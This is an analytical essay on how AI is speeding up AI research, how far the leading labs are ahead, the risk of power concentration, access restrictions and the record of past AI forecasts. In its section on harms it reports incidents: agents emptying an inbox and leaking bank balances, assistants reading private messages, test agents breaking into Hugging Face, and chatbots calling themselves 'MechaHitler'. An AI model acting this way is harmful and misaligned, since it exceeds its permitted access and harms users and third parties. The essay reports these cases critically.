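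The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If the 26% that Claude leads took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does. By June, human review of code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

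### Has it made Anthropic faster?

In August Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gave a higher estimate. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

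METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

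METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to what Anthropic said in August and even closer to what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the unpublished version of the August report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

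METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its staff also heard that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. The new findings suggest the criticism was fair.

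Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average. If 90% of the company's work went 12 times as fast, all of its work together would go about 5.7 times as fast (1/(0.1 + 0.9/12)), which is well outside METR's range. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

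METR's conclusions are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the information was commercially sensitive and that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up could hand others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons make sense, but the redactions also keep the knowledge of how to automate AI research inside Anthropic. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress might appeal to investors. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

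### How far behind everyone else is

Evidence from one company can't show whether it is pulling ahead of the others. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, one possible reason is that earlier scores understated what Anthropic's models could do. In that case, part of the apparent acceleration would come from later scores measuring the models' ability more accurately.

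The leading companies are also close together. Stanford HAI reports ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, OpenAI's had 1,481 and that of the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,424. On the standard formula for such ratings, the chance that a voter prefers a model with a lead of d points is

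1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

People would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time. But the votes behind these figures measure which answers people like, and a model could write equally pleasant answers while being much worse at running a long research project.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. It also finds that the top score on its index has been rising by 14 points a year, so the lag amounts to

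14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points

For comparison, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The lag is therefore a little over a quarter of that 17-point gain. A laboratory that can wait a few months to match the leaders' capabilities loses little.

The lag could still matter if the leader's pace rises. The table shows what happens after a year, starting from a gap of 4.7 points.

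| What happens | Gap in points | Time the followers need to reach the leader's current level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody speeds up | 4.7 | 4 months |
| The leader doubles its pace, and the followers do the same four months later | 9.3 | 4 months |
| The leader doubles its pace and the followers don't | 18.7 | 16 months |

The middle row could describe a world in which everyone learns the same methods. The bottom row applies only if the leader has something others can't copy, such as secret methods or far more computing power. It probably overstates the danger, because followers can use the leader's released models in their own research, hire its staff and read what it publishes.

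Even a constant four-month lag can determine who gets a patent or who first finds a serious flaw in widely used software. The four-month figure also leaves out the time the leader's models spend unreleased. If an internal model is three months ahead of the public ones, an open-weight model four months behind the public ones is seven months behind what the leader's staff can use. Outsiders may not notice such a gap opening. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, but otherwise kept its old pace.

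Open-weight models also depend on companies willing to release them. Meta resumed doing so in August. The Daily AI Digest reports that Mark Zuckerberg wants everyone to have a highly capable personal agent, while some commenters saw the move as the tactic of a company that had fallen behind. If the commenters are right, Meta may stop once it catches up. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model led the best open one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024.

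Falling prices make older AI abilities available to more people. Epoch estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. A small laboratory can soon afford work that it could not afford the year before. But lower prices also let the leader run more agents. If the price falls tenfold, a university that could run 100 agents can run 1,000, and a company that could run 30,000 can run 300,000, which is still 300 times as many. The university may benefit more, since its first thousand agents probably do more useful work than the company's last thousand.

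### From research to money and power

A lasting lead in research could affect who controls whole industries, whereas a weak shopping assistant might cost a household a few hundred dollars a year. The lead would have that effect only if the leader turned its results into something people will pay for before its rivals did. Developing a product might take days in software, but a new drug still needs years of trials, so a rival four months behind could run its own trials at almost the same time unless the leader holds a patent.

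The leader would also have to keep the profits. If four companies sell models of nearly equal quality, they have to compete on price, and much of the benefit goes to their customers. Stead and Hobbs, however, describe a developer that makes its systems available to everyone but still captures almost all of the economic benefit, which could happen if its customers had no good alternative or couldn't easily switch. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that no company yet earns as much as 1% of the world's income.

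Wealth can buy political influence through lobbying, donations and ownership of the media, but laws limit some of this and rival firms can lobby too. A company would have more direct influence over a government that relied on its AI for government work and found it hard to change suppliers. Changing suppliers is likely to be easier while several companies offer similar models.

AI could also give power to a small group by reducing its need for other people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Projects of that size have needed many people to cooperate, and people can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. That would require agents reliable enough for 100 people to supervise. The bottleneck in code review suggests that Anthropic is still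 some way from that.

Finally, courts, elections and competition authorities would have to fail to correct the imbalance. These four steps (a lead that becomes products, profits that last, wealth that becomes political power and institutions that fail to respond) are not independent. If they were, and each had an even chance of happening, the chance of all four would be one in 16. But 80,000 Hours argues that wealth, political control and control over information reinforce one another, so a company that got through the first two steps would probably find the others easier.

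Much of the writing on this subject concerns an extreme scenario, a permanent seizure of power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, lists a "rogue corporate actor" among those who might use very powerful AI to dominate the world, and treats extreme concentration of wealth as a separate risk. Concentration can do harm well before anyone seizes power. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, but still expects that concentrated wealth could worsen other harms from AI. For example, a few rich firms could weaken the rules meant to prevent accidents. Bales argues only that such a combination is plausible enough to study, and the evidence so far doesn't support a stronger claim.

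### Restricting access

Keeping a dangerous model away from the public makes it harder to misuse, but leaves its developer and a few chosen partners with abilities that nobody else has. A measure that reduces either misuse or this concentration of ability can easily make the other worse.

The case for restricting access to a model is strongest when defenders need time. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to attackers as soon as they get it, but if the companies that maintain the software get it first, they can repair many of the flaws beforehand. The argument is stronger still for biology, because defending against a new disease takes much longer than repairing a program. A developer can later withdraw a model it hosts or add safeguards to it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

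*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay whose author is affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard, argues for wide access to AI models. It says AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in computer security, because a hospital or small business could have its own AI security staff, provided it can use a good model. Wide use also exposes a model's faults to millions of people, while a failure inside a company or an intelligence agency could go unnoticed. Journalists, legislators and courts also need strong models to keep watch on governments and companies that have them.

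The essay also argues that a model reliable enough for national security, or for training its own successor, should be reliable enough to release with good safeguards. This is less convincing, because a company can watch a few thousand employees much more closely than hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will try to get around the safeguards. The essay acknowledges that the two situations differ but argues that monitoring could deter misuse. A spy has little reason not to try if the only risk is a refusal, but the risk of being caught may put them off. OpenAI, the author's employer, earns money from wide access, so it has an interest in this side of the argument.

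The two sides conflict less if restrictions are narrow and temporary. Astra's limits on hacking don't hinder most scientists, but they do affect security researchers outside the approved group. A developer could set a date for wider release, such as three months after the main software companies get access, and commit to giving new reasons for any extension. It could also lend an unreleased model to universities that compete with its own researchers, if those universities can keep it secure. Unless someone else paid for the computing power, only rich universities would benefit.

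None of this removes the advantage a company gets from using a withheld model to build the next one. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Those evaluators would know what models the company has, but they couldn't give anyone else access. A stricter rule would bar a company from using a model for its own research if the model is too dangerous for outsiders to use even under supervision. OpenAI came close to this in September, when it paused much of its own work with its most capable models. A company that did this alone for long would lose ground to its rivals, so the rule would probably have to apply to all of them.

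## What was forecast, and what do forecasters expect next?

Most forecasts about personal assistants have come true late, often by about a year. Forecasts about research have been more accurate, and OpenAI was too cautious about mathematics in its forecast for scientific discoveries. But few forecasters said in advance exactly what would count as success, and some have since graded their own forecasts.

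### Assistants arrived late

In October 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said that personal assistants able to manage diaries and organise projects were about a year away, according to Semafor's *AI companies are betting on fast progress* (2024). Three months later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. According to Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Altman's colleague Kevin Weil expected ChatGPT to start filling in paperwork and booking hotel rooms that year.

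Products that could do some of this appeared on time. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and advertised it with an animation of it booking a trip, but few people used it. Fortune (2025) reported that the research firm CB Insights surveyed more than 40 customers of agent companies in March 2025 and heard about problems with reliability, integration and security. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, titled his essay on that year's products *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*.

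The large consumer companies followed in 2026. Google announced in May that Gemini would carry out tasks across Android apps, and Apple introduced its long-delayed new Siri in June (Shivam, *AI in 2026*, 2026). After Meta launched Muse in September, The Economist's *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* (2026) said the era of personal agents "may at last have arrived".

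A reviewer who tried 12 agents in late 2026 found that Dots, OpenAI's assistant, spotted calendar clashes and collected related emails into one document, a job that would otherwise have taken 45 minutes (Asharq Al-Awsat's *اختبرتُ 12 وكيلاً من وكلاء الذكاء الاصطناعي... وإليكم النتائج*). This is close to what Suleyman described. He was about right if he meant that such a product would exist, but about a year early if he meant one that people would want to keep using. However, one reviewer's good results over a week don't show how often these agents make mistakes. At the end of November, Miley (2026) still called autonomous agents a "coming wave" in *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses*.

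In July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that the development of agents over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". Paul and Rozen report in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* that he was discussing a reorganisation in which Meta had laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 people to AI teams. His remark was therefore mainly about agents at work, and it doesn't imply that they had stopped improving. But it does show that a forecasting error can do harm, because Meta had reorganised partly because it expected faster progress. Zuckerberg then predicted larger benefits within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest.

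### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, made much more detailed predictions. For mid-2025, it predicted advertisements for "personal assistants" that could order a burrito and would ask before buying anything. These assistants would struggle to attract many users. Agents would be unreliable, and the best ones would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

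The forecasters' own organisation, AI Futures Project, judged in early 2026 that the passage about assistants "seems correct" (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). An outside check in mid-July 2025, *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025), had argued that agents were behind, but OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that month. The passage was also fairly easy to get right, because it would fit any disappointing assistant, whether nearly ready or almost useless.

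The numerical predictions are a stricter test. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. To see what that means for later dates, divide the time the scenario allows by 0.65. The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI take over programming and then all AI research during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the pace, that becomes

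21/0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months

or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends on how they averaged the results. When they averaged the individual predictions instead of groups of them, they got 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The individual results varied widely:

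| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A company value of $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| A lead of three to nine months for the top company | Zero to two months among the top American companies |

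Other forecasters also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. In a survey, they predicted a top score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the best was 81%. OpenAI later found that many of the problems models often failed had faulty tests that rejected correct answers, which may explain part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of such misses.

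Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*50*, 2026) that the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Even a good forecaster will get some details wrong. If a scenario has 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. It is therefore fairer to judge the scenario by its pace than by whether every detail came true.

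*AI 2027* predicted that AI would make the leading company's AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In early 2026, its authors thought reality was behind that prediction, but it looks more accurate now. METR's estimates for Anthropic in October imply that AI had made the company's progress about 1.8 times as fast. However, METR's range is wide, and it measured how quickly models were improving, while *AI 2027*'s prediction was about the speed of work on algorithms.

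### Predictions about research

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. The five to ten years begin only once there is "powerful AI", which he defined as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026. If it arrived at the end of 2026, the forecast period would finish between the end of 2031 and the end of 2036.

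Amodei was predicting a tenfold speed-up in biology. AI has perhaps doubled the pace of research at his own company, and more of the work in biology is physical. I therefore doubt the tenfold figure, but this doesn't refute the forecast, because Amodei expected the gain to come from much better AI. According to Marcus, Amodei also told the Financial Times in January 2025 that AI would be able to do what a PhD student can do that year. The two research papers that graders rejected in 2026 suggest this was premature, at least for open-ended research.

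OpenAI's forecast was too cautious. In late 2025, its *AI progress and recommendations* predicted that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. By May 2026, OpenAI's model had overturned a long-held belief about one of Erdős's problems, and in November an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Ziare.com's *OpenAI publică rezultate în matematică, informatică și fizică* reports that OpenAI has also released a result that suggests the exponential time hypothesis, the idea that certain problems have no fast solution, may be false. Most computer scientists believe the hypothesis, so they will want to check the result carefully. These results don't show that AI has reached the same level in medicine or materials science.

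### The research intern

In autumn 2025, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that the company would have AI capable of intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, according to The Information. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the intern goal. It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

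OpenAI used an AI system to judge from its own researchers' sessions whether agents had succeeded, leaving out unclear cases. More than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November, OpenAI reported that agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

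Tasks that take a few days are longer still, so agents probably complete fewer than a third of them alone. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because the definition allows for human direction. But the definition doesn't specify a success rate, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its goal in September, in June or not at all.

The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of cases when they monitored model training, but in only 25% when they wrote the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, though one said an agent had suggested important ideas, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты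 OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

### Which harms did people foresee?

Gabriel and colleagues published their list of risks in 2024, before assistants that take actions were widely used. The table compares part of that list with what has happened since.

| Risk on the list | What has happened since |
| --- | --- |
| Accidents from misread instructions | Agents emptied an inbox and posted a user's bank balances in a company chat |
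| Loss of privacy | Assistants read messages that users thought were private and kept copies of mail |
| Malicious use | Attackers uploaded harmful add-ons for OpenClaw |
| Manipulation | Models changed people's opinions in trials, but researchers had told the models to do so |
| Emotional dependence | Heavy users of chatbots do worse, but trials haven't shown that chatbots are the cause |
| Unequal access | People with a weaker model got slightly worse prices in an office experiment |
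| Many assistants crashing a service by booking at once | No well-documented case yet |

The list was a good guide to what could go wrong for users. But it gave no dates or probabilities, and a prediction that a new product will cause accidents is almost certain to come true. It also concerned assistants that work for users. Anyone watching only consumer products would have missed the most serious break-in so far, in which agents in a company's own test broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

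*AI 2027* predicted that training agents to program and browse would also make them good hackers. When its authors graded this in early 2026, they thought AI was very good at helping human hackers but were unsure how well it could hack alone. The Hugging Face attack has since removed much of that doubt. *AI 2027* also predicted that AI could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons, and its authors judged this to be on track. They based that grade on OpenAI and Anthropic having tightened their own safety classifications, which is weaker evidence than a trial of what people can do with the models.

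The scenario predicted no incidents in 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, which included Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The authors were unsure whether this counted as an exception, because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

Forecasters have also predicted harms that didn't occur. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of the next five years got a good deal right, but the rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected didn't happen. One of AI 2027's authors later acknowledged that AI propaganda had been less effective than people feared, Second Thoughts reports. One likely reason is that propagandists can't easily get people into the long conversations that made AI so persuasive in trials.

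### Why AI can impress in research before it is reliable

The same model can prove a famous theorem and still be a poor choice to manage someone's bank account. Time horizons help explain this. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

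Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The model may finish much faster than a person would, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean it can work alone for eight hours.

A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model is expected to fail half the time. METR's figures from January 2026 put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. Even with the full 20% reduction, GPT-5's horizon would be about 49 times GPT-4's.

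The 80% horizon is much shorter. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies that k is about 0.58. If the curve held at higher success rates, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 7 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 7 seconds. The last figure is far outside what METR can measure, and newer models do better, but it illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

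A researcher can often accept a low success rate because they can try many times and keep what works, but someone who gives an assistant ten errands wants all ten to go right. The table compares the two cases, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one of 10 attempts works | All 10 errands work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 65% | Almost never |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
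| 80% | Almost always | 11% |
| 99% | Almost always | 90% |

OpenAI published results for only about 9% of the problems it gave its mathematics model. The other 91% did mathematicians little harm, but a personal assistant that booked only 9% of flights correctly would be useless.

The researcher's advantage depends on recognising a success easily. A computer can check a proof in Lean, but someone who receives ten papers on an open-ended question may have to read all ten, and might choose one that is convincing but wrong. Failed attempts also have to be harmless, which isn't true of experiments on patients.

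Some personal tasks allow failures too. A user can ask for five drafts of a letter and throw away four. An assistant that reports it couldn't book a table does much less damage than one that books the wrong evening. If developers get assistants to stop when they are unsure, the assistants could be safe enough for many errands well before they succeed 99% of the time. Tests should count harmful failures separately. In November OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal, the company's own test of everyday tasks, at about a seventh of the cost. A higher average score is good for users, but it doesn't measure how often the model would make a harmful mistake.

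### What forecasters expect now

OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes this as a system that can advance machine learning and AI safety under human supervision. OpenAI hasn't stated how likely it is to meet this target, and says it would slow or stop if it couldn't make the work safe.

Some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to a September 2026 paper reported on by the Brazilian magazine Exame. More than 20 people wrote the paper, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Pachocki.

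A rough calculation can produce such a date, but changing the assumed doubling time or success rate can shift it by more than a year. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. A three-month project is about 500 hours of work, or five doublings from 16. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May that horizons were doubling about every four months. At that rate, the 50% horizon would reach three months around November 2027. At seven months per doubling, the average since 2019, it would take until early 2029. If the 80% horizon is a tenth as long, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, it would reach three months around the end of 2028 even at the faster rate.

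METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so even the starting point is uncertain. Most of its tasks also have answers that a program can score, while a three-month research project usually doesn't.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, who gave much later dates for a much harder goal, artificial general intelligence. The institute defines this as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for the strong forecasters. An AI that could do a researcher's job in 2028 would be compatible with these dates, because research is only one occupation. The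 institute says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, became more cautious during 2025. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. The blog post *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. People may disagree about whether that came true, because AI already helps to build its successors and "meaningfully" could refer to almost any amount of help. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in November OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

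### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Many forecasts of faster progress depend on AI speeding up the research that produces better AI. This feedback clearly exists, and the dispute is about whether each improvement would make the next one come sooner, even without more chips or people.

Suppose agents do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and making the software twice as efficient lets twice as many agents run. The easiest improvements come first, so each one takes more effort than the last. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

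2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and r is 2, the next two take about 8.5 and 6 months, and progress keeps speeding up. If r is 0.5, they take 24 and 48 months, and it fades. The feedback sustains itself only if r is above 1.

Nobody knows r with any confidence, and it could fall as researchers run out of good ideas. *AI 2027* forecasts very rapid progress but allows for this possibility. If the cost of training a model of a given quality normally halves every year, AI that made research 100 times as fast would halve it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before progress hit a limit.

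The model also assumes that research needs only agents, but AI researchers need chips too, because they test ideas by training models. The feedback could continue if agents can make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully, but if every idea needs a large experiment, a million agents would spend most of their time waiting for chips. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied this question with data from four AI companies and got opposite answers depending on whether they adjusted for the growing size of the most advanced experiments.

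OpenAI's records suggest that research progress depends on much more than how long agents run. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked. OpenAI measured only running time, which Fortune (2026) described as three days of "research output", but an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. According to iXBT, agents' running time grew from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher by October. Yet on OpenAI's version of Epoch's capability index, its models had improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024.

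The comparison is rough because the two figures use different versions of the index and cover different periods, and much of the growth in agents' work is too recent to have affected released models. OpenAI's pauses over the summer may also have slowed its progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests a larger effect, but faster progress at either company doesn't show that r is above 1, because both have also had more chips. A clearer test would be whether a company's software kept improving at a rising pace after its computing power stopped growing.
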